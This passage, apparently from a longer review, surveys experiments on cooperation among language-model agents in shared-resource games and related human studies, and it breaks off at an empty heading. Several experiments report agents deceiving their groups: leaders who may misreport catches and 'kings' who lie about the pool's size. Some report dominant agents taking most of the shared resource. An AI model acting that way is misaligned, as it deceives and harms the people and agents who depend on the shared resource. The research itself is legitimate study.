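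A language-model agent is selfish only if its instructions make it so. In some experiments, each agent is told to maximise its own points, while in others the prompt describes the game without stating a goal. If an agent has not been told to pursue its own payoff and takes less than it could, it may be reproducing habits from training rather than solving a dilemma.

### The GovSim fishery

The standard test is GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents, all copies of one model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month has four steps:

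1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch.
2. The program carries out all the catches at once and then makes them public.
3. The agents discuss the situation in ordinary language.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses for good. A run lasts at most 12 months.

The group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, which gives each agent 120 tons over the year. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each. Taking slightly too much is more tempting. An agent that takes 15 tons instead of 10 leaves the lake 10 tons short the next month. If all five agents then cut back equally to restore it, each gives up 2 tons, and the agent that took too much is still 3 tons ahead. If the others refuse to cut back, that agent has to give up 10 tons to restore the lake and ends up 5 tons behind.

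Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models in this fishery and in two mathematically equivalent scenarios, one about a pasture and one about a polluted river. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47% and GPT-4 Turbo with 40%. Most of the others never did, and the smallest models emptied the resource in the first month.

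Poor foresight contributed a good deal to these failures. Survival improved significantly when the prompt spelled out what would happen if everybody fished above a certain amount, although this changed neither the payoffs nor the available actions. Discussion also reduced overuse by 21%. But cooperation was fragile. When a fifth agent instructed to maximise its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch per agent fell from 66 tons to 35. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to fish less.

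### Where the baseline stands in 2026

More recent models handle the arithmetic of a commons well, but their behaviour still doesn't match the incentives well. Huynh and colleagues showed this with a game about a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, all players lose what they have left with probability *p*. If each player contributes a fair share of 20, the pool reaches 120 and everyone keeps the other 20. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40(1 − *p*), which is 36 at a risk of 10% and 4 at a risk of 90%. Contributing therefore benefits the group only when the risk is above 50%.

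Four of the five models contributed about the fair share at every positive risk, and four contributed even when the risk was zero. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When asked separately, several of them correctly identified which strategy paid more at each level of risk, but their contributions hardly changed. Telling the agents that only their own payoff mattered reduced most of the contributions at zero risk. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and the fair share at high risk.

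None of the models reliably exploited or abandoned its partners when doing so would have increased its own payoff. When a model played with five scripted players who never contributed, the target was unreachable and its best reply was to contribute nothing, but no model settled on that strategy. Groups of identical models can therefore look cooperative while following a fixed habit of splitting the target equally. In mixed groups, that habit left no margin for error, so the group often missed the target when one agent stopped contributing in the last round.

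Under scarcity, agents depart from self-interest in the opposite direction, by overusing the shared resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gave four copies of a model the role of households that generate some electricity and draw the rest from a shared reserve, which replenishes fastest at an intermediate level. Each agent had instructions to keep its own supply running and could not communicate with the others. Groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve when it could replace what they needed. When their needs exceeded its peak replenishment by a fifth, early requests averaged 1.21 times that peak, and within five to seven rounds the reserve had fallen below the level at which it replenishes fastest.

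Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that, under the same rules and with a discount factor of 0.95 per round, users who each cared only about their own supply would have sustained the reserve. The agents behaved like much less patient users and later suffered the shortages they had caused. Unlike Hardin's herdsmen, who each gain by adding a cow, these agents overdrew the reserve even though restraint served each of them better in the long run.

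Selfish instructions combined with imitation lead to something closer to Hardin's tragedy. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three dilemmas and translate them into code. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group, and half for one that served the agent itself. Because the code runs without further calls to the model, they could simulate groups of up to 256 agents. They then let a population of 512 simulated users copy the model and attitude, selfish or group-serving, of users who had earned more. When groups had 64 members, the population moved towards selfish strategies and low total payoffs.

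Group size matters partly because it changes the payoffs. The public goods game has a multiplier of 2, so an agent that contributes 1 loses a net 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more by chance, so a group that happens to have many contributors can outearn the rest of the population and attract imitators. Nearly every group of 64 resembles the population average, so contributors in large groups rarely get this advantage.

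### Elected leaders

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added leaders to the GovSim fishery. In the elected groups, four of the agents are candidates, each with a persona that is altruistic, prosocial (it values both its own and the group's catch), individualistic or competitive. Before every harvest, the candidates write policy agendas and the remaining agents vote. The agenda of the candidate with the most votes goes into everyone's prompt. After the harvest, only the leader sees the individual catches, and it reports on them, truthfully or not. The leader's role in this hierarchy is purely advisory, because it cannot set anyone's catch.

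The experiment compared elected leaders with permanent ones and with groups that had none, using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most groups had eight agents, and a run lasted up to six harvests. These are the results for GPT-4o with prompts that encouraged honesty:

| Leadership | Total catch | Harvests survived | Runs that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0% |
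| Permanent, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 | 40% |
| Permanent, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | 80% |
| Permanent, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 90% |
| Elected (average) | 179 | 4.5 | 63% |

Across all models and settings, groups with elected leaders caught 55% more than leaderless groups and survived more than twice as long. They also caught 17% more than groups with permanent leaders, but the average for permanent leaders includes competitive ones, who ruined their groups almost at once. A permanent prosocial leader outperformed the average for elected leaders in this test, in the same test with prompts that permitted deception, and with 20 GPT-4.1 agents. Elections helped mainly because voters usually rejected selfish candidates, which matters when nobody knows in advance what a leader will be like.

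The comparison with leaderless groups is harder to interpret because those groups consisted entirely of neutral agents, while many of the groups with leaders included agents prompted to care about the group. The leaders also supplied a written plan before each harvest. To measure how much leadership contributed, researchers would have to give a leaderless group the same personas and plan. Even with elections, only 10% of GPT-4o runs lasted when most candidates were selfish and deception was allowed.

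### Bosses and kings

Leaders who can take more than others are far more dangerous than leaders who advise. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapted a laboratory experiment that Elinor Ostrom and the economists James Cox and James Walker ran with human participants. Four agents share a pool that starts at 120 dollars. The game lasts up to 12 rounds. In each round, an agent can take up to 30 dollars, and whatever is left doubles, up to a maximum of 120 dollars. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what all four leave behind.

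Borah compared groups of equals with three unequal arrangements. A boss has the same limit as the others but moves last, after seeing their choices. A king also moves last and can take everything that is left. In the final version, the king alone sees the size of the pool and can lie about it. The table gives the percentage of five runs that lasted all 12 rounds:

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
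|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across the eleven models Borah tested, survival fell by 35% with a boss, 73% with a king and 87% with a king who could lie. The larger the share the dominant agent took, the sooner the group collapsed.

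A selfish king had little reason to do this. If all four agents take 15 a round, the pool stays full and each earns 20 a round, or 240 over the game. A king who takes the remaining 75 in the first round earns 25 and ends the game. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what was left on average, and their groups never survived a second round. Yet when Borah asked the six models in the table, outside the game, to choose between taking the maximum now and harvesting sustainably, they gave the right answer 92% to 96% of the time. As in the disaster game, a model's correct answer to a question about payoffs did not predict how it would play.

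Survival fell in the boss condition even though a boss cannot take more than a worker, so greater extraction rights cannot explain the drop. Moving last may have encouraged bosses to take what others had left, or the description of the roles may have changed how the agents behaved. Borah's agents also could not talk, punish or remove a king, so the experiment measures the effect of unchecked power.

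### Joining a group that can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chooses to join a group with sanctions or one without, then decides how much of 20 tokens to contribute to that group's project, which multiplies contributions by 1.6. Members of the group with sanctions can then spend tokens from a separate allowance to reward or punish one another. Each reward token adds 1 to the recipient's payoff, and each punishment token subtracts 3.

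If all seven agents join the same group, an agent who contributes 20 tokens gets back only 4.6, so withholding the contribution gains 15.4. The other six can cancel that gain by spending one token each on punishment, which takes a total of 18 from the agent who withheld. But each of them would rather leave the punishing to the others, the same second-order problem that undermined punishment funds among imitators.

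| Model | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
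| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The first four are conventional models. The rest are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Most of the reasoning models often avoided the sanctioning group, and o1-mini and o1-preview contributed little or nothing in most of their decisions. o1-mini's written reasoning included the point that without sanctions it would earn most by contributing nothing. But o3-mini at medium effort always joined the sanctioning group and never free-rode, though it rarely contributed more than about half of its tokens. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort were each run only once.

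The cooperative models hardly punished anyone. People in the original experiment punished more than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Rewards only move tokens between members of the group, whereas each token spent on punishment destroys four in total. All seven agents in each group were copies of the same model, so no group included a determined free rider, and groups that hardly punished have not shown that they could deter one.

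Later evidence suggests that reasoning no longer separates models that defect from models that cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models almost always defected in one-round dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half of the time in most of the games. However, *CoopEval* told agents to maximise their own points, which in a single round means defecting, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stated no goal.

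### Contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation

CoopEval is the most direct comparison of institutions, because the same six models faced the same four dilemmas under each of them. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma version, T, R, P and S were 3, 2, 1 and 0. Tewolde and colleagues tested four ways of changing the game:

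- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players meet new partners each round and see those partners' recent behaviour. In a fuller version, they also see how the partners' earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** An agent can hand its decision to a mediator whose plan is public. The mediator might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does.
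- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on what they do.

For mediation and contracts, the agents write the proposals themselves and vote on which to use. Good proposals are simple in the prisoner's dilemma. Under the mediator just described, delegating never yields less than defecting, and it yields a payoff of 2 instead of 1 if the other player delegates too. A contract only has to make a lone defector transfer more than 1 to the other player.

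The next table puts all four dilemmas on one scale, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after 1,000 steps of simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | – |
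| Reputation | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller form of reputation can all sustain complete cooperation among selfish players, so the gaps in cooperation reflect how well the models used them. The models found reputation the hardest to use. Agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, which removes much of the incentive to build a good reputation. Agents did even worse when they also had information about their partners' partners.

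Contracts did not benefit everyone equally. Gemini without reasoning earned 1.14 on this scale, more than full cooperation would have given it, while GPT-4o earned 0.45. Contracts among trained learners likewise let the proposer take most of the gain. The program also enforced every contract and carried out every mediator's plan without reducing the agents' payoffs, which gave both mechanisms an advantage over repetition, where agents must do the punishing themselves.

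Selection raised cooperation in CoopEval but destroyed it in Willis and colleagues' large groups, although both allowed repeated play. The results probably differ because agents in CoopEval could punish defectors with less harm to others. Its repeated games had two or three players, so retaliation fell mostly on the defector. Willis and colleagues' agents saw only how many of the others had cooperated, and in a group of 64, an agent that retaliates against one defector also harms the 62 other players.

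### Copying peers and voting on norms

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied how agents in a fishing community learn what counts as a fair catch. The agents had no payoff table and had to infer the effects of fishing from experience. In each round, an agent chose how hard to fish, could pay to punish someone, and read about the recent actions and earnings of a few others. The agents then proposed norms in plain language and voted for one, and the program announced the winning norm to everybody. A run ended when the first agent starved from earning too little, when the fish stock collapsed, or at the fiftieth round, so too much restraint could end a run as well as overfishing.

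Using DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, Gupta and colleagues tested how long groups lasted when agents could see how successful peers behaved, vote on a norm, do both or do neither. Groups lasted 16 rounds on average with neither, 18 when they could only see peers' behavior, and 27 when they could only vote. Groups that started with selfish norms and could only vote lasted 38 rounds, sometimes longer than groups that could do both. This is probably because an agent that overfishes looks successful until the stock declines, so imitation spreads overfishing before the damage appears. Voting did not help every model. With voting alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted 17 rounds, compared with 32 for the other two models.

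Agents can also copy strategies from the previous generation. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) used a game in which one agent gives up part of its resources and a randomly chosen partner receives twice that amount. Donors see information about the recipient's past behaviour. After the game, the top-earning half of the agents survives, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. As with image scoring, generous strategies can last only if donors favour generous recipients. Cooperation evolved differently in societies built on different models, even though all followed the same inheritance rule.

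### Rules that agents write themselves

In most of these experiments the researchers chose the institution, but in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents in a GovSim fishery write their own laws as short computer programs. A law can cap catches, fine offenders, move fish between accounts and a common treasury, or expel a member. The software tests each proposal and shows the agents a preview of its effects. If a majority approves, the law takes effect automatically in every later round. Such a law is therefore much stronger than an elected leader's agenda, which agents could ignore.

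Each of the five agents needs 7 fish a round to avoid starving, or 35 in total. Rehm tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, with five runs per model in each setting. When the lake could supply 50 fish a round, 75% of runs lasted 12 rounds without starvation if the agents could make laws, compared with 52.5% if they couldn't. This difference was no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. When the lake's capacity shrank until it could supply only 32.5 fish a round, the share was 5% whether or not the agents could make laws.

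In the harshest setting, the supply fell to 28 a round, enough for exactly four agents, so without savings somebody had to leave or starve. Only 2.5% of the groups with laws avoided starvation. Bills whose preview named an agent to be expelled made up 17% of all bills across the three settings, but only 1.6% of them passed, compared with 35% of bills for catch limits.

Allowing one agent to enact laws without a vote removed that obstacle, but only 15% of groups then avoided starvation. The difference from the voting groups could have been due to chance. Extended reasoning raised the figure to 27.5%, as did a treasury of 100 fish. The groups with extended reasoning succeeded by reducing their membership, while nearly all the successful groups with a treasury kept all five agents alive by sharing out the reserve, which made expulsion almost unnecessary.

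### Coalitions remain untested

No published experiment appears to have let language-model agents join or leave lasting coalitions in a commons or a prisoner's dilemma. Borah notes that the experiment with bosses and kings omits coalition formation, among other things. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studied 2,400 episodes in which language models sorted themselves into groups, but it examined whether the groups were stable, not whether they protected a shared resource.

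Two of the institutions above resemble coalitions. Agents could enter or leave Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' sanctioning group every round, although membership did not commit them to contribute. CoopEval's mediator is like a coalition that lasts for one decision. Agents join voluntarily, and the mediator can make them cooperate with one another and defect on outsiders, as the leaders in the grid simulations did. Its success suggests recent models will accept a binding commitment when they benefit from it, but does not show whether they would stay in a coalition that charged a tax, expelled members or competed with a rival.

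### Famous games, assigned roles and newer models

A language model that cooperates in a well-known game may be repeating what it has read about that game. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models performed best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect that its simplicity or its frequent appearance in training text helped. Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs partly to prevent such recall. Huynh and colleagues removed the game's name and references to disaster from their prompt. Contributions hardly changed, so an obvious label is not the only cue, and an equal division of the target is easy to work out without one.

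The role a prompt assigns can outweigh the payoffs. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026), four agents played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen in 53 policy scenarios. In 12 of these, the payoffs made polluting, or an equivalent choice, the equilibrium. Agents with personas describing their motives almost never reached that outcome, even when given the full payoff table. Without personas, two Qwen models reached it in 65% to 90% of cases, while Llama-8B and Mistral-7B still did not.

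But removing the personas did not always make the models play rationally. In the scenarios where the payoffs favoured clean production, removing the personas and showing the payoffs cut Qwen-32B's rate of reaching an equilibrium from 96% to 17%. All four models in this experiment were small, and larger ones may read a payoff table better, but Rehm found a similar sensitivity to the prompt in newer models. Adding one sentence could raise agents' approval of their own expulsion from 2.5% to 91%. Agents approved the same expulsion law on 8% of ballots when the preview named the victim and on 55% when the removal would happen later, although the law's eventual effect on the group's food supply was the same.

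Experiments with copies of one model have a related weakness. Five copies with the same prompt tend to reason alike, much as Bertrand and colleagues' two learners moved together because they shared a table. A real fishery would bring together agents from different companies with different instructions. CoopEval and Huynh and colleagues mixed models, and both found that results depended on the other players. Groups of agents may also match people's overall level of cooperation without matching how individuals behave. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) makes that distinction by comparing language models with human participants in a prisoner's dilemma on the same networks.

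The choice of model changes nearly every result. GPT-4o cooperated the most under Borah's kings and earned the least under CoopEval's mediators. Many findings about leaders, sanctions and norms come from GPT-4o and other models of its generation. The experiments from the second half of 2026 used newer models such as GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3, often in smaller, cheaper versions that make it affordable to run thousands of games. None of the experiments described here tested the most capable models available in December 2026.

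## Evidence from people and from pricing software in use

The programmer of a simulation decides how the agents learn and whether a coalition's rules bind them. Researchers who study people and real markets have less control, so causes are harder to isolate, but they can discover that a simulation's assumptions are wrong. In laboratory games, people cooperate more than simple selfish learners do if they keep the same partner or can talk to each other. In the best-studied market with pricing software, the sellers seem to have cooperated at their customers' expense.

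### Three hundred rounds with one partner

In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah had pairs of people play 300 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without telling them when the game would end. In one version, a player got 10 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 if both cooperated, −1 if both defected, and −10 for cooperating with a defector. *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* (Erev and Roth, 2007) reports that cooperation in this version rose from about 30% in rounds 51 to 100 to above 50% in the last 50 rounds.

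Simple models of selfish learning predict a decline in cooperation instead. Erev and Roth call a model "foresight-free" if it ignores the effect of a player's choice on what others do later. One such model picks whichever action has had the highest average payoff so far. Against a partner who cooperates 30% of the time, cooperating earns an average of −6.7 and defecting earns 2.3. If the partner becomes more cooperative, both averages rise, but defecting always earns 9 more. A learner that uses only these averages therefore defects more and more.

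The payoffs are also much harsher than the standard ones. Under the conditions Waltman and Kaymak proved, memoryless Boltzmann learners would defect almost all the time, and Pavlov could not be an equilibrium no matter how patient the players were. But two tit-for-tat players would be in a Nash equilibrium if the chance of another round was at least 82%, so people who expected a long game had a selfish reason to reciprocate.

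In a master's thesis in 2000, H. Danieli tested whether keeping the same partner affected cooperation. Participants came in groups of four and played the same game in pairs on computers. When the pairs stayed fixed, cooperation reached 65% in the last 50 rounds. When the program re-matched the four players after every round, it was only 15%. The comparison shows that a lasting partner sustains cooperation, but it doesn't show whether people reciprocate out of foresight or because they think it fair.

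Models of learning without foresight predict behaviour well where reciprocity has no role. In ten games in which one player's gain was the other's loss, such a model predicted a pair's play better than the average behaviour of 16 other pairs did. Erev and Roth argue that these models may also suit large groups, where each person has little effect on the rest. A crew in a fleet of hundreds may therefore behave more like a simple Q-learner than a crew that shares a bay with only one other crew would.

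Random variation in payoffs makes learning to cooperate harder for people too. Yoella Bereby-Meyer and Alvin Roth found that it slows each player's learning, so the other player gains less by cooperating and learns even more slowly. Fishing crews face this kind of variation because their catches depend on the weather.

### Commons that survived

Hardin expected herdsmen to ruin an open pasture unless someone restrained them. Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998) cites field studies from around the world in which local users made their own rules and sustained a shared resource for long periods. Other commons did collapse, so she concludes only that overuse is not inevitable.

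Government control often made things worse. Many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s, which stripped local rules of legal force. The governments lacked the money and staff to monitor use, so in practice anyone could use resources that villagers had once controlled. In Nepal, Wai Fung Lam compared more than 100 irrigation systems. The farmer-run systems, often with dams of mud, rock and timber, produced higher yields than government systems with modern concrete and iron structures. Later work extended the data to 229 systems and again found that farmers' systems performed better.

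Ostrom first tried to find the specific rules that successful communities shared, but gave up because they varied too much. Ostrom, in *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, her published Nobel lecture, counts 27 kinds of rules about who may use a resource and 112 about how they may use it. She therefore looked for more general features that long-lived systems had and failed ones lacked, and called them design principles. Four of them bear directly on the simulated institutions:

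- **Clear boundaries.** Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- **Monitoring.** The people who check on users are users themselves or answer to them.
- **Graduated sanctions.** A first offence brings a very small penalty, and repeated offences bring larger ones.
- **A say in the rules.** Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.

Few of the simulations include all four. In Peleteiro and colleagues' trading game, the boundaries were weak because an expelled free rider could join another coalition unrecognised. Sigmund and colleagues' punishment fund imposed its full fine on a first offence. Members of Salazar and colleagues' coalitions could leave over high taxes but could not vote on them. Grim trigger, or permanent retaliation, can keep a pair of Q-learners cooperating, but it would ruin a fishery after one mistake, and Ostrom found no community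 that used it.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed over 100 studies of the principles, and about two-thirds supported them. This evidence is broad but cannot establish cause. Ostrom's team screened over 500 case studies to find a small set with enough detail, and those cases may not be typical. Good rules may also result partly from trust that already existed. In a study of 178 groups of forest users, groups that monitored more had denser forests, even after the researchers accounted for how organised the groups were and how much they relied on the forest. More monitoring may protect trees, but people may also guard a forest more carefully when it still has plenty of them.

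### Talk, fines and agreements in the laboratory

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested communication and sanctions in a laboratory commons to separate these causes. In the basic game, eight people each divided 10 or 25 tokens a round between a safe investment that paid 5 cents a token and a shared resource whose return depended on how much the whole group put in. The group earned the most when it put 36 tokens into the resource. In equilibrium, it would put in 64, or 8 per person.

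Without communication, people overused the resource. They earned 37% of the maximum with 10 tokens each and −3% with 25, which let them overuse it more. Many followed rules of thumb, such as putting in more whenever the last round's return had been above 5 cents. Because many did this at once, the return fell sharply, they cut back, and the cycle began again. Peter Deadman later programmed artificial agents with similar rules. Their earnings rose and fell in the same way, and they also did much worse with 25 tokens. Simple agents can therefore reproduce how people behave in a commons when those people cannot talk to each other.

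The next table shows average earnings in the 25-token game as a percentage of the maximum. The last row comes from later sessions in which experienced participants could write their own agreement.

| Arrangement | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no sanctions | −3 | −3 |
| Sanctions only | 39 | Gains wiped out |
| Talk before every round | 62 | 62 |
| One discussion, then sanctions | 85 | 69 |
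| Own agreement with own fines | 93 | About 90 |

In the 10-token game, groups that talked earned close to the maximum, though talk should not have helped selfish players because nobody enforced their promises. People broke their agreements on only 19 of 368 occasions. Players saw only the group's total use, so they scolded the unknown offender at the next meeting, and that often worked.

Sanctions alone failed because people used them too much and sometimes in revenge. Some people who had been fined punished low users of the resource, whom they suspected of fining them. The clearest evidence for combining talk with sanctions is the rise from 39% to 85%, because the experimenters decided which groups could talk. The 93% figure is harder to interpret because the four of six groups that chose to adopt an agreement may have been more cooperative to begin with. The other two averaged 56%.

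Later evidence casts more doubt on punishment than on talk. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports an experiment with a more realistic nonlinear payoff, in which punishment raised neither cooperation nor the yield, but non-binding agreements helped. Guala (2010) accepts that costly punishment works in laboratories but finds little support for it in ethnographic and historical records. The institutions that communities develop usually limit the burden on those who impose sanctions and keep members dealing with one another indefinitely.

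Rules that outsiders impose can also limit overuse less than communication does. Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues ran a similar game in ten Colombian villages with people who depended on local resources. Players in five villages could talk to each other, while those in the other five faced a rule limiting everyone to the level of use that was best for the group. The rule carried a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round and a penalty for exceeding the limit. Players under this rule took more than those who could talk. The result applies to weak enforcement, which is realistic for rural areas, and stricter inspection might have worked better.

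Laboratory behaviour may also carry over to real resources. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt had Brazilian fishers play a public goods game and then measured their nets. Fishers who contributed more in the game used nets with larger holes, which let young fish escape.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

Simulated agents often join coalitions by a fixed rule, but people chose their own groups in an experiment that Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published in 2006. It forms the first chapter of Gürerk (2007), *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*. In each of 30 rounds, 84 participants, divided into seven populations of 12, joined a group with or without sanctions and decided how much of 20 units to contribute to its project. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues later gave language models the same choice, with the same multiplier and the same prices for rewards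 and punishments.

Only 37% of people chose the group with sanctions at first, but 93% did in the last round. Over the whole experiment, members of that group contributed 91% of their units, compared with 14% in the group without sanctions. Cooperative people may have preferred sanctions, but this does not explain the whole gap, because 80% of people who moved to the group with sanctions contributed more than before, and 27% went from contributing nothing to contributing everything.

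In the first round, members of the group with sanctions earned 38.1 on average, against 44.4 in the group without, because they spent so much on punishment. Free riders in the group without sanctions earned the most, and in the second round more people copied them. High contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than these free riders only from the fifth round on.

Social learning therefore worked against cooperation until people could see the longer-run results. In a later experiment, Gürerk showed new participants how an earlier session had turned out. These participants joined the group with punishment more readily, reached full cooperation sooner and lost less to punishment than those without this information. Copying what earns the most seems to help in a dilemma when people can see long-run results instead of only immediate ones.

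The second-order free-rider problem was also smaller than a purely selfish model suggests. Of the people who moved to the group with sanctions, 63% punished someone as soon as they arrived. By the last ten rounds, there was so little left to punish that high contributors who punished earned only 1.3% less than those who did not. Peer-punishers in Sigmund and colleagues' simulations benefited in the same way once defection became rare. Gürerk found that punishment was essential, because cooperation declined in groups that could only give rewards.

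Seven populations are a small sample, but Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. These are the results for the last round, where 52 is the most that everyone could earn by contributing fully and 40 is what all would earn by contributing nothing:

| City | Chose sanctions | Contribution with / without sanctions (of 20) | Earnings with / without sanctions |
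|---|---|---|---|
| Bologna | 81% | 16.1 / 3.0 | 48.0 / 41.8 |
| Nuremberg | 88% | 18.9 / 3.4 | 50.6 / 42.0 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 / 2.2 | 42.6 / 41.3 |
| Utrecht | 92% | 18.2 / 2.1 | 49.1 / 41.3 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 / 1.3 | 45.3 / 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 / 2.4 | 45.8 / 41.4 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 / 2.0 | 50.1 / 41.2 |

The original result met all the replication criteria in five cities. In Oxford and Warsaw, people contributed much more under sanctions but did not earn significantly more, because expensive punishment can offset the gains from cooperation. All sessions used the same price for punishment and the same population size, so they do not show whether sanctions would still prevail if punishment cost more or the population were larger.

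### Rank and leadership

Cronin, Acheson and colleagues (2015), in *Hierarchy is Detrimental for Human Cooperation*, ranked people within groups of ten, by their performance on computer tasks or at random. Two players at a time each had 20 units and could put any number into a pot. If the pot fell short of 20, they lost what they had put in. If it reached 20, it doubled to 40, and the higher-ranked player proposed how to divide it. If the other refused, a lottery that favoured the higher rank gave the whole pot to one of them. In a control condition without ranks, both had an equal chance in the lottery.

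Pairs reached the threshold less often when they had ranks, mainly because lower-ranked players contributed less. Whether people had earned their rank or received it at random made no difference. Rank may have mattered because a lower-ranked player could lose by contributing. If two equals each put in 10 and split the 40 evenly, each ends with 30, up from 20. But by Cronin and colleagues' calculation, a selfish player ranked eight or nine places above a partner should offer only 4 of the 40. The partner would then end with 14, less than the 20 they would have kept by contributing nothing.

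The higher-ranked player could solve this by contributing all 20 and still end with 36. Higher-ranked players did contribute more as the rounds went on, but often not enough. This is a threshold game in which both players can gain from contributing, so it is not a prisoner's dilemma. But lower-ranked players faced the same problem as subordinates in Bao and Banzhaf's simulated hunts, where rank took away most of the reward for cooperating.

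How people gain their rank can affect cooperation when it tells others something about their past behaviour. In Antonioni, Pereda and colleagues' *Collaborative hierarchy maintains cooperation in asymmetric games* (2018), people first played a public goods game that determined their rank, then a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which higher ranks earned more from every outcome. They cooperated less in the second game when rank had depended on individual earnings than when it had depended on the group's earnings or on chance. People seem to have taken a high individual rank as a sign that its holder had free-ridden. Ranking by group earnings did not reduce cooperation compared with random ranking, but every condition had ranks, so the experiment does not show that hierarchy itself is harmless.

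Leaders do better when they enforce contributions. In another of Gürerk's experiments, team leaders chose whether to reward or punish their teammates. Almost all began with rewards, but most eventually chose punishment. Cooperation broke down completely under leaders who rewarded, while leaders who punished kept contributing at a high level, as did their teammates. The experiment compared two kinds of leader, so it does not by itself show that a team needs a leader. In a working paper, the economist Ernst Fehr reports that when judges decided on sanctions, people who had contributed were almost never punished. This removes the revenge that had wasted money in Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's experiments.

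The experiments suggest that rank harms cooperation when it entitles someone to the proceeds and can help when it carries responsibility for enforcement. Evidence from whole organisations is less clear. *Despotism promotes dyadic cooperation through enhanced interdependencies in non-human primate societies* describes mixed support for theories that hierarchy improves human coordination and motivation.

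### A trained policy that divides the resource

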